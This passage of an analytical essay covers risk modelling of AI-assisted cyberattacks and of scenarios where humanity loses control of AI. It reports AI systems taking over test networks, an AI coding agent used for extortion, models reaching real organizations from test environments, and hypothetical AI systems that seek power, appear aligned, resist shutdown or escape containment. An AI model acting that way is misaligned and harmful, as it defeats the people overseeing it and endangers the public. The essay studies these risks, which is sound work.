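Multiplying the nine tactics' chances of success is correct only if each is the chance for an attacker who has already completed the earlier steps. Suppose an attack has three steps, and each works 90 percent of the time against careless companies and 10 percent of the time against careful ones. If half of all companies are careless, each step works half the time on average, and multiplying these averages gives 12.5 percent. The true chance of success is (0.9³ + 0.1³) / 2, or 36.5 percent. It is higher because an attacker who has completed the first step is probably facing a careless company, where the other two steps are also likely to work.

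Murray and colleagues deal with this by asking experts for each tactic's chance of success given that the previous one succeeded. In the example, the second step works for 82 percent of attackers who completed the first, and the third for 89 percent of those who completed both. Multiplying 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 then gives the correct chance of completing all three steps.

The method therefore works even when the steps depend on each other, as long as people answer a difficult question correctly. Much of the evidence behind the baseline describes companies in general, such as how many have software that detects intruders or keep a backup disconnected from the network. Companies where an intruder has already gained high privileges probably have worse defenses than average. If the baseline doesn't fully allow for this, 6.4 percent is too low.

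Some tactics also occur several times in one attack. An intruder may need to spread to a dozen machines, and a method that worked on the first will probably work on the others. The expert has to combine all of this into one probability.

Treating every tactic as a plain success or failure creates another error. The ransomware model counts an attack as failed, with no damage, if the group steals the data but can't encrypt the files. With the baseline values, the ten groups would steal data about 160 times a year and complete the attack about 128 times. The other 32 thefts add nothing to the estimated damage, although criminals can demand money for stolen data alone. Murray and colleagues note that Cl0p, a well-known ransomware group, increasingly does this.

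### Testing a whole route

A test of a complete attack includes these dependencies, so no one has to estimate them. The UK's AISI built a simulated network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 of them on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version did so in 6 of 10.

The average number of steps completed doesn't show how many attacks succeeded. An average of 16 could mean that every attempt stalled halfway, or that half of them finished and the others failed immediately. A company that wants to know whether an intruder would reach its data needs the number of completed attacks.

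Small gains in the chance of success at each step make a large difference over 32 steps. If every step were equally hard and independent, an attacker would need a 96.3 percent chance of success at each step to complete 3 attacks in 10, and 98.4 percent to complete 6 in 10. An expert asked to estimate a single step could hardly tell these two chances apart.

However, ten attempts per version are too few to measure the difference between the two. If both were equally good and completed 9 of their 20 combined attempts, then more than a third of the time chance alone would produce a gap of at least three completions. The results do establish that both versions can complete the attack, which a step-by-step estimate could only suggest.

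AISI's network had no active defenders, and the AI system faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. At a company with a security team, an intruder may get only one attempt before somebody notices. On AISI's network, an attacker could start again after each failure, so one with a 3 in 10 chance of success per attempt would have a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

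Putting the test result into the formula would therefore be a mistake. Replacing the ransomware model's 0.064 with 0.6 would raise the annual damage from $102 million to $960 million, but the 0.064 allows for defenses that the test network didn't have. A test of this kind also can't measure the formula's other three terms, which are how many criminals would use the system, how often they would attack and how much their victims would lose.

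Zero Energy, the harder network that GPT-6 Astra took over, was closer to a real target because it had stronger controls, but it had no active defenders either. The most useful next test would keep those controls, add a team of defenders, and measure how often the AI system finished its attack before they stopped it.

### Routes outside the nine scenarios

A real incident that fits none of the nine scenarios shows that the list is incomplete. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in 2025 to extort money from 17 organizations in a month. The agent looked for ways in, broke into the networks, stole data and wrote the ransom notes. The closest scenario is the OC2 data theft, but that attacker starts by buying stolen logins. Breaking in through a software flaw appears only in scenarios with more capable attackers. In this incident,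 a weak attacker used a stronger attacker's route, which is a change we might expect AI to bring.

Murray and colleagues chose their scenarios in a way that makes this kind of gap likely. They favored attacks with a long history and removed combinations that seemed unrealistic, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure. These rules are reasonable for describing the present, but they exclude any attack that seems unrealistic now and that AI later makes possible.

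The formula has the same difficulty. If no amateurs attack power stations today, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and multiplying zero by any uplift still gives zero. An analyst would have to estimate the new number directly, without past attacks as a guide. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this and say that entirely new kinds of attack would need a different method.

Some omissions are easier to fix. They sorted possible targets into four groups, but none of the nine scenarios covers the fourth, transportation and emergency services. No scenario involves a bribed employee either. They also measure all harm in dollars, so an attack that killed hospital patients would count only for its financial cost. And every scenario begins with a human attacker, so none covers an AI system that attacks without anyone telling it to.

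A model based on ATT&CK can still cover new methods of attack, because ATT&CK's tactics are broad goals, such as getting into a network, and a new way of getting in would count under the same tactic. But the probability assigned to that tactic might be wrong, because it comes from attacks that people carried out with older methods. AI might also make a tactic unnecessary. If an AI agent could find the valuable files from the first machine it reached, the attacker wouldn't need to spread to others, and a model that required this step would underestimate the chance of success.

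Several of the nine experts argued that the hardest part of joining a ransomware operation isn't technical. LockBit, for example, asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin, and criminals also need a reputation that makes victims take their threats seriously. AI that writes better malware provides neither the money nor the reputation, so an estimate of how many new groups AI would create will be too high if it omits these requirements.

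Adding up the risks in the nine scenarios wouldn't give the total risk from AI-assisted attacks, even with perfect estimates. Some of the extra groups attacking small companies might have previously attacked large ones or used another method, and each scenario includes new attackers without accounting for where they came from.

### Thresholds and Bayesian networks

Estimates like these are meant to help decide when an AI system is too dangerous to release. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) explain the method in a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They want to make it possible to say, for example, that if a system scores above a certain level on a benchmark, one can be 90 percent confident that the expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion. American aviation regulators already set numerical limits on risk, requiring that failures which would prevent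 a plane from flying and landing safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

A numerical claim also makes mistakes easier to find. If a model predicts that losses will increase tenfold and they stay the same, something in the model needs correcting. A prediction that losses will increase "significantly" would be much harder to refute.

The limits AI companies set for themselves are mostly less precise. OpenAI's "High" level for cyber risk, for example, includes a system that can automate complete operations against "reasonably hardened targets". Two people could watch the same test and disagree about whether the target was reasonably hardened. Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley reviewed such limits and found that they typically weren't based on specific threat models.

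Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks to set better ones. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts, with arrows showing which facts affect the probability of others. When there is new evidence about one fact, the computer updates the probabilities of those connected to it. Their example is phishing, which they break down into variables that somebody could collect data on.

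A hypothetical example shows how a test result can change a risk estimate. Before testing its new AI system, a company thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the system is dangerous, meaning that it would greatly help people who send phishing e-mails. The company uses a test that 90 percent of dangerous systems and 30 percent of harmless ones would fail, and the new system fails it. Out of 100 systems like this one, 18 of the 20 dangerous ones and 24 of the 80 harmless ones would fail. The chance that the new system is dangerous therefore rises to 18 out of 42, or about 43 percent.

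If the system then fails a second, equally good and independent test, the chance rises to 69 percent. If the second test merely repeats the first one's questions, it adds almost no evidence, and the chance should stay near 43 percent. A company that had decided to hold back any system above 50 percent would wrongly hold back this one if it counted the same evidence twice. A well-drawn network prevents this error by showing that both results depend on the same questions, much as an attack tree avoids counting the cost of a reusable badge twice by giving the badge a single leaf.

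The nine SaferAI models are already simple Bayesian networks, with the benchmark score at the top and the terms of the formula below it. They can give the chance that a whole attack succeeds, but they can't reliably give other probabilities, such as the chance that one tactic worked if another did, because each tactic depends only on the one before it and on the benchmark. Updating a network with evidence from partly successful attacks would require many more connections, and someone would have to estimate each one. Murray and colleagues rejected attack trees because of the same problem.

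## Judging a stepwise scenario of losing control of AI

Some AI catastrophe scenarios resemble a single route in an attack tree. For example, a developer builds a very capable AI system, the system pursues goals that nobody intended, and after a few more steps, people permanently lose control of it. A reader can analyze such a scenario much as they would the burglary of a safe, although some of the methods work less well for AI scenarios.

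Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, complains that most writing on these risks is vague about how the harm would come about, and sets out a pathway for each of six risks. Each pathway has a hazard (a potential source of harm), an event and a consequence. For "sudden loss of control", they are:

- hazard: an AI system with superintelligent capabilities;
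- event: the system creates bioweapons and builds drones;
- consequence: human extinction.

Chin took this pathway from *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in 2025, and concedes that some readers may find it unrealistic. A reader can judge it in five steps:

1. Rewrite the scenario as a tree, with a definite goal at the root.
2. State what the AI system would have to be able to do, and what it would have to be inclined to do.
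3. Mark each step as observed, shown in a test, or conjectured.
4. Look for missing requirements and missing branches.
5. Report a conclusion that includes its conditions.

### Drawing the tree

Chin's pathway is called loss of control but ends in extinction, and these are different goals. People could lose control of AI and survive. The reader has to pick one as the root, because the choice decides which other routes count. With extinction at the root, the tree looks like this:

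- **An AI system causes human extinction** (all of the following)
  - A developer builds a superintelligent AI system
  - The developer puts it into use
  - The system pursues goals that lead it to harm people
  - The system creates bioweapons and builds drones
  - These weapons kill everyone

The three-line summary leaves out the step about harmful goals, but Chin writes that the system must be "sufficiently misaligned". This step needs its own line because much of the disagreement about AI risk is about it.

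The step about weapons is ambiguous. It is an AND node if extinction takes both bioweapons and drones, but an OR node if either is enough.

### Abilities and inclinations

"Superintelligent" is too broad for an attack tree. If it means that the system can do anything, the steps about weapons follow by definition and nobody can dispute them. The reader should replace the word with specific abilities.

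*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) shows how to judge a stepwise scenario of losing control of AI. Its argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring great power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out. They also understand reasonably well what gaining power over people would let them do. A system could have one of these properties without the others, so a reader can ask for evidence of each.

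Chin's case for the harmful inclination rests on two theoretical claims. The orthogonality thesis is that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that power helps with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals would all tend to seek it. According to Chin, people who argue from these claims usually treat catastrophe as the default outcome and don't spell out the physical steps.

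The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible, and Carlsmith points out that intelligence and goals could still be strongly correlated in practice. He also distinguishes a system that would never seek power in unintended ways from one that merely won't in the circumstances it actually encounters. The second is easier to build, so the step should state both the inclination and the circumstances.

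### Marking the evidence

An observed step has happened outside a test. A step shown in a test has happened under conditions that someone set up, and a conjectured step has done neither. All five steps of Chin's pathway are conjectures, but some have weaker versions with better evidence:

| Step | Mark | Weaker version | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer builds a superintelligent system | Conjectured | AI systems outperform experts at some tasks | Shown in tests |
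| The developer puts it into use | Conjectured | Developers put very capable systems into use | Observed |
| The system pursues goals that lead it to harm people | Conjectured | AI systems act outside the limits their operators intended | Observed |
| The system creates bioweapons and builds drones | Conjectured | Language models give significant help to people developing bioweapons | Disputed |
| The weapons kill everyone | Conjectured | None | None |

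In 2026, developers disclosed that models under test had reached real organizations through misconfigured test environments. Such an incident supports the weaker version of the third step, but it doesn't show that an AI system would pursue a harmful goal through a long series of further steps. People on both sides of the argument tend to confuse the two versions. Some cite an incident as if it confirmed the whole scenario, while others dismiss it because the whole scenario hasn't happened.

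The marks describe the evidence for a step, not its probability. For example, a human landing on the Moon was a conjecture in 1968, but it was quite likely.

### What the pathway leaves out

Telling the pathway as a story reveals two missing requirements. The system needs equipment, materials, and people or machines to work with, and it succeeds only if nobody stops it in time. An analyst may be unable to estimate how likely the second is, but should still include it in the tree.

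Carlsmith gives reasons to think people would act. He expects smaller failures to serve as warnings, and notes that companies have strong reasons to avoid mistakes that cost trillions of dollars. But he is pessimistic about international cooperation and expects the less responsible developers to take risks, which would put pressure on the others. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reviewed the argument in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). According to a summary posted below the review, he doubts there would be warnings on that scale, because few systems would be able to do trillions of dollars of damage but unable to cause a catastrophe.

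Whether a branch is missing from an attack tree depends on the tree's root. Chin also describes a "gradual loss of control", in which AI systems replace human labor and people slowly lose their autonomy. This requires neither superintelligence nor weapons. The scenario doesn't end in extinction as Chin describes it, so it would be a missing branch only if the root were loss of control. His precedent is the Flash Crash of May 2010, when trading algorithms helped erase almost $1 trillion in market value in less than half an hour. Automated trading had spread through the market for years before that. The market soon recovered, so the crash illustrates how a gradual change can end in a sudden failure, but not how people could lose control permanently.

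Carlsmith mentions other branches. Someone might put a dangerous system into use by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without a strong commercial reason. A system that lacks one or more of his three properties might also seek power. In a reply to Soares, he adds that the largest category of danger may be "things we can't think of right now". That category is the tree's "other" branch, and the fault-tree experiments suggest that readers will give it too little weight.

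### A conditional conclusion

After these checks, a fair report on the pathway might read:

An AI system that can plan and carry out weapons production could cause human extinction if a developer builds and uses it, its goals lead it to harm people, it obtains the physical means, and nobody stops it in time. All these conditions are conjectures, though weaker versions of some have better evidence. Laying out the pathway doesn't establish how likely the conditions are, and there may be other routes to extinction.

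This is as strong a claim as Chin makes. He assigns no probabilities and says that each pathway is only one scenario for its risk. The summary "AI will wipe out humanity" leaves out his conditions, and dismissing the scenario with "this is just speculation" ignores whether those conditions could come true.

### When a step fails

If a route depends on drones and an engineer proves that nobody could build enough of them, that route fails, but another route may reach the same goal without drones. The more routes that need drones, the more the proof matters. Critics are often tempted to attack the most vivid part of a scenario, though it is often the easiest part to replace.

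Every version of sudden loss of control requires a highly capable AI system. A proof that nobody can build one would rule out all of these routes, though not gradual loss of control. Because the sudden routes share this requirement, Chin places most safety measures against them early in the pathway. He suggests halting development when models come close to dangerous levels of automated research, which would protect people whatever the later steps turned out to be.

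The opposite error is to conclude that the AI can reach the goal because refuting individual steps never rules it out. Someone who answers every failed step with "then the AI would do something else" makes a claim that no evidence could count against, much like the security claims that Herley criticizes. The answer deserves weight if it names another route, which a reader can then check in the same way, and otherwise belongs in the "other" branch.

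Ruling out several routes can also be evidence that the goal itself is harder to reach. In his exchange with Soares, Carlsmith says it's harder to describe how an AI system would take over without advanced biotechnology or nanotechnology, especially if it can't hack into everything. Soares thinks that these technologies and a few others are easily sufficient. If research ruled out several of those routes and the remaining ones all looked much harder, that would be a reason to lower the estimated probability of the whole scenario, even though an unknown route could still exist.

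### The multiple-stage fallacy

Probabilities allow for steps that may or may not happen, but small differences in judgment about each step can change the result a lot. Six independent steps that each have a 50 percent chance will all happen 1.6 percent of the time. At 80 percent per step, the result is 26 percent, and at 90 percent it is 53 percent. Few people could say with any confidence whether the chance of an unprecedented step is 50 percent or 80 percent.

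Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded Soares's institute, calls the misuse of such calculations the "multiple-stage fallacy". One of his examples is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination in 2016. Trump won it. Jeff Kaufman, writing as jefftk (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky's account of what goes wrong:

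- People estimate each step by itself, when they need its probability given that all the earlier steps have happened. Even people who know this adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than living through one.
- They overlook other ways of reaching a stage, so some of the steps they multiply aren't necessary.
- They avoid very high and very low probabilities. With enough stages, anything then looks improbable, which tempts a skeptic to list more.

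The first mistake can cause a large error, as with the careless and careful companies in the section "Modeling and testing AI-assisted cyberattacks". If advanced AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control, each of six steps toward catastrophe might have a 10 percent chance if it is easy and a 90 percent chance if it is hard. The chance of all six happening is then about 27 percent, but multiplying the average chance of 50 percent for each step gives 1.6 percent.

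Yudkowsky had called one of Kaufman's posts an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the fallacy. The post estimated the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman answered that he had used conditional probabilities and knew of no other path to revival likely enough to matter. He conceded that it is hard to imagine the earlier steps as having really happened. He also admitted that his first version had so many categories of "other" problems that they alone made failure 75 percent likely.

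He still thinks that breaking a forecast into steps usually helps. Businesses do this to predict how many people will go from one stage of a sale to the next, and he says that it works much better than guessing the total. However, a business can correct its estimates by counting how many people complete each stage, which nobody can do for the loss of control of AI. The success of sales forecasts is therefore weak evidence that the method works for AI risk.

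Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct if every step is necessary, so a reader shouldn't dismiss an estimate just because it has many steps. It makes more sense to ask which steps aren't necessary for a catastrophe, and which of the probabilities would change if the earlier steps had happened.

Long lists of alternatives cause the opposite problem, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out. If a writer lists ten independent routes to catastrophe and gives each a 10 percent chance because that sounds low, the chance that at least one works is 65 percent. If the true figure for each route is 1 percent, that chance is less than 10 percent.

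### Five percent or 77 percent

Carlsmith's argument is a good test of these objections, because he gives a probability for every premise. Each is conditional on the ones before it, and all refer to the period up to 2070:

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI systems with the three properties, at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
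| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will, but that look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe, which destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5% |

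Carlsmith says people should hold these numbers "very lightly". His low and high estimates for the premises gave answers ranging from about 1 to 40 percent. His central estimate also moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. By May 2022, he had raised it to more than 10 percent.

He discusses most of Yudkowsky's objections himself. A catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, so he calls the product a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two. He also rewrote the argument with three premises, in case using six had lowered the result, and again got about 5 percent. But he had tried to keep his answers consistent across the versions, so this is a weak check. He also suspects the estimate could be too high, because the argument feels to him like "a very specific way things could go" and most people he discusses it with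 were already worried about AI.

Soares put his own numbers into the three-premise version and got 77 percent. Swapping one number at a time locates the disagreement:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Carlsmith's result with only this number swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 6% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% | 12% |
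| Unsafe ones take power from humanity on a catastrophic scale | 20% | 95% | 22% |

Their different expectations of how soon such systems will arrive explain little of the gap. Most of it comes from disagreement about how hard safe systems are to build and whether people could contain unsafe ones, so evidence on those two questions would do the most to settle the argument. The comparison is inexact because Soares used a broader definition of dangerous AI systems.

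Soares also recommends breaking survival, not just catastrophe, down into steps. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's model, in which a catastrophe requires all six conditions, with Soares's, in which any one of several conditions could cause it. In a tree, the first is an AND node and the second is an OR node. The choice between them can decide the answer before anyone has looked at the evidence. A person who gives every condition a 50 percent chance would put the risk at 1.6 percent if catastrophe requires six conditions, but at 87.5 percent if survival requires three.

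Carlsmith replied that survival might not require everything on Soares's list. For example, a research community that isn't very competent might still succeed if the problem turned out to be fairly easy. Yudkowsky makes the same objection to lists of steps toward catastrophe, and it is just as valid here. Anyone who draws both trees should check whether each entry in them is really necessary.

### Calculating the risk of losing control

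Risk assessment methods from nuclear power and aerospace could be more rigorous than one person's estimates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) provides a framework and a workbook for applying them to AI. Assessors go through an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge and the actions open to it, and trace how each could lead to harm. They then estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten.

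The inputs are the assessors' judgments, informed by tests, experience with similar systems and expert advice. The framework requires assessors to record their evidence and assumptions so that others can challenge them, but it can't make the judgments more accurate. The bands also show how uncertain the estimates are. If three steps each have a chance between 1 and 10 percent, the chance of all three is between one in a million and one in a thousand.

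A risk assessment posted in June 2026 gives a much more precise answer, a 12.8 percent chance of losing control of advanced AI by 2070, with a 90 percent range from 11.3 to 14.4. It uses a bowtie diagram, which has the unwanted event in the middle, a fault tree of its causes on the left and a tree of its consequences on the right. Each of the six causes has a starting probability and two or three barriers that might fail. One cause is an AI system that only appears to share its makers' goals. Multiplying its starting probability of 0.20 by the failure probabilities of its three barriers, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.45, gives 2.7 percent. The total is the sum over the six causes.

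The input probabilities come from published estimates, surveys and reports, but often only indirectly. For many of them, the researchers noted that there was "no direct quote" for the figure and that they had inferred it. The estimated chance that an AI system escapes containment, for instance, rests largely on experiments in which Yudkowsky, playing an AI, tried to talk a human guard into letting him out. For systems that disable their off switches, the researchers cite Carlsmith for a 65 percent figure for resistance to shutdown, but none of his six premises is about shutdown. His two 65 percent figures are for whether people can build the systems and whether those systems do great damage.

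The range is narrow mostly because the simulation draws all 23 inputs on the left side independently, so high and low values tend to cancel out. The total would be about 4 percent if every input were at the low end of the study's own ranges, and about 30 percent if every input were at the high end. The inputs could easily be wrong in the same direction. For example, three of the six causes depend on the same techniques for keeping AI systems aligned with human goals, and if these work badly for one cause, they will probably work badly for the others.

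The study also treats the six causes as mutually exclusive, but three of them could be steps on a single route, since an AI system that seeks power might also deceive people and disable its off switch. The study presents the agreement between its result and expert estimates as reassuring, although it used some of the same estimates as inputs.

Another of its results is mislabeled. The study reports that, if people lose control, the expected severity is only 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10, and concludes that safety measures would limit most of the harm. But under the study's own formula, the 1.85 has already been multiplied by the 12.8 percent chance of losing control. Without that factor, the central values give about 14. This is a total for six kinds of consequence, so it doesn't belong on a ten-point scale.

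The calculation can still show which judgments matter most. Changing only the starting probabilities of the six causes moves the total from 8.2 to 17.9 percent, a bigger effect than any group of barriers has. But these probabilities also have the least evidence behind them. The SaferAI models of cyberattacks, by contrast, could start from the number of attacks criminals already carry out.

### Is an AI system like an attacker?

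Much of this disagreement is about whether a dangerous AI system would defeat safeguards deliberately, like the saboteur who jams both valves, or fail by accident, like valves that happen to stick. Yudkowsky argues that developers of advanced AI need a "security mindset". A security engineer can't rely on a flaw staying hidden, because someone will be looking for it. Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, replies that machine learning doesn't start with an adversary searching for flaws. He argues that an AI system becomes an adversary only if its developers make it one, whereas a bank has to deal with thieves whatever kind of safe it buys.

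Pope's point matters most for the early steps of a scenario. While a developer is training a system, there may be no attacker to choose the weakest point, so it would be wrong to assume that every possible flaw will appear in the worst combination. Fault-tree reasoning fits these steps better. If training does produce a capable system with harmful goals, that system can choose its route in the later steps, and attack-tree reasoning applies. Using attack-tree reasoning from the start assumes that training will produce such a system, which is the step people disagree about.

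The boundary isn't sharp, though, because the effect of training can resemble an attack even if there is no attacker. Training is a search for whatever scores well, and it can find gaps in the scoring rules without any intention to exploit them. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that AI systems may satisfy their objectives in ways that their designers didn't anticipate.

People also disagree about whether early fixes would last. A comment on Soares's review quotes Yudkowsky as predicting that fixes made through training wouldn't hold up against a system's deeper and more general ways of thinking. Another commenter sees no reason why a system that has learned good goals would drop them as it became smarter. Carlsmith, in the review itself, sees some chance that AI systems will "just do what you train them to do". Tests on today's systems can't settle this, because their results may not hold for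 much more capable ones.

An AI system is harder to analyze than a backup program. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that an engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and transformers and combine their known failure rates, but nobody can yet divide a modern AI model this way. Developers also keep retraining and replacing their models, so an attack tree for an existing model should name the version. Nobody can examine a future model, so a tree for one has to list the model's assumed properties instead.

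There are also few past incidents to check the tree against. Chin's precedent for a sudden loss of control is the Chilean coup of 1973, in which the military overthrew an elected government that could do little to stop it. The coup shows that an established system can lose power quickly to an organized group inside it. But the plotters already had an army, and the case gives no basis for estimating how often this would happen with AI.

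The AI system may be more inventive than the analyst, and this is the hardest difference to allow for. A company can hire testers about as skilled as the burglars it fears, but no human tester can match a system that outperforms every human expert. If a step in such a tree seems impossible, the analyst should write only that people haven't found a way to do it.
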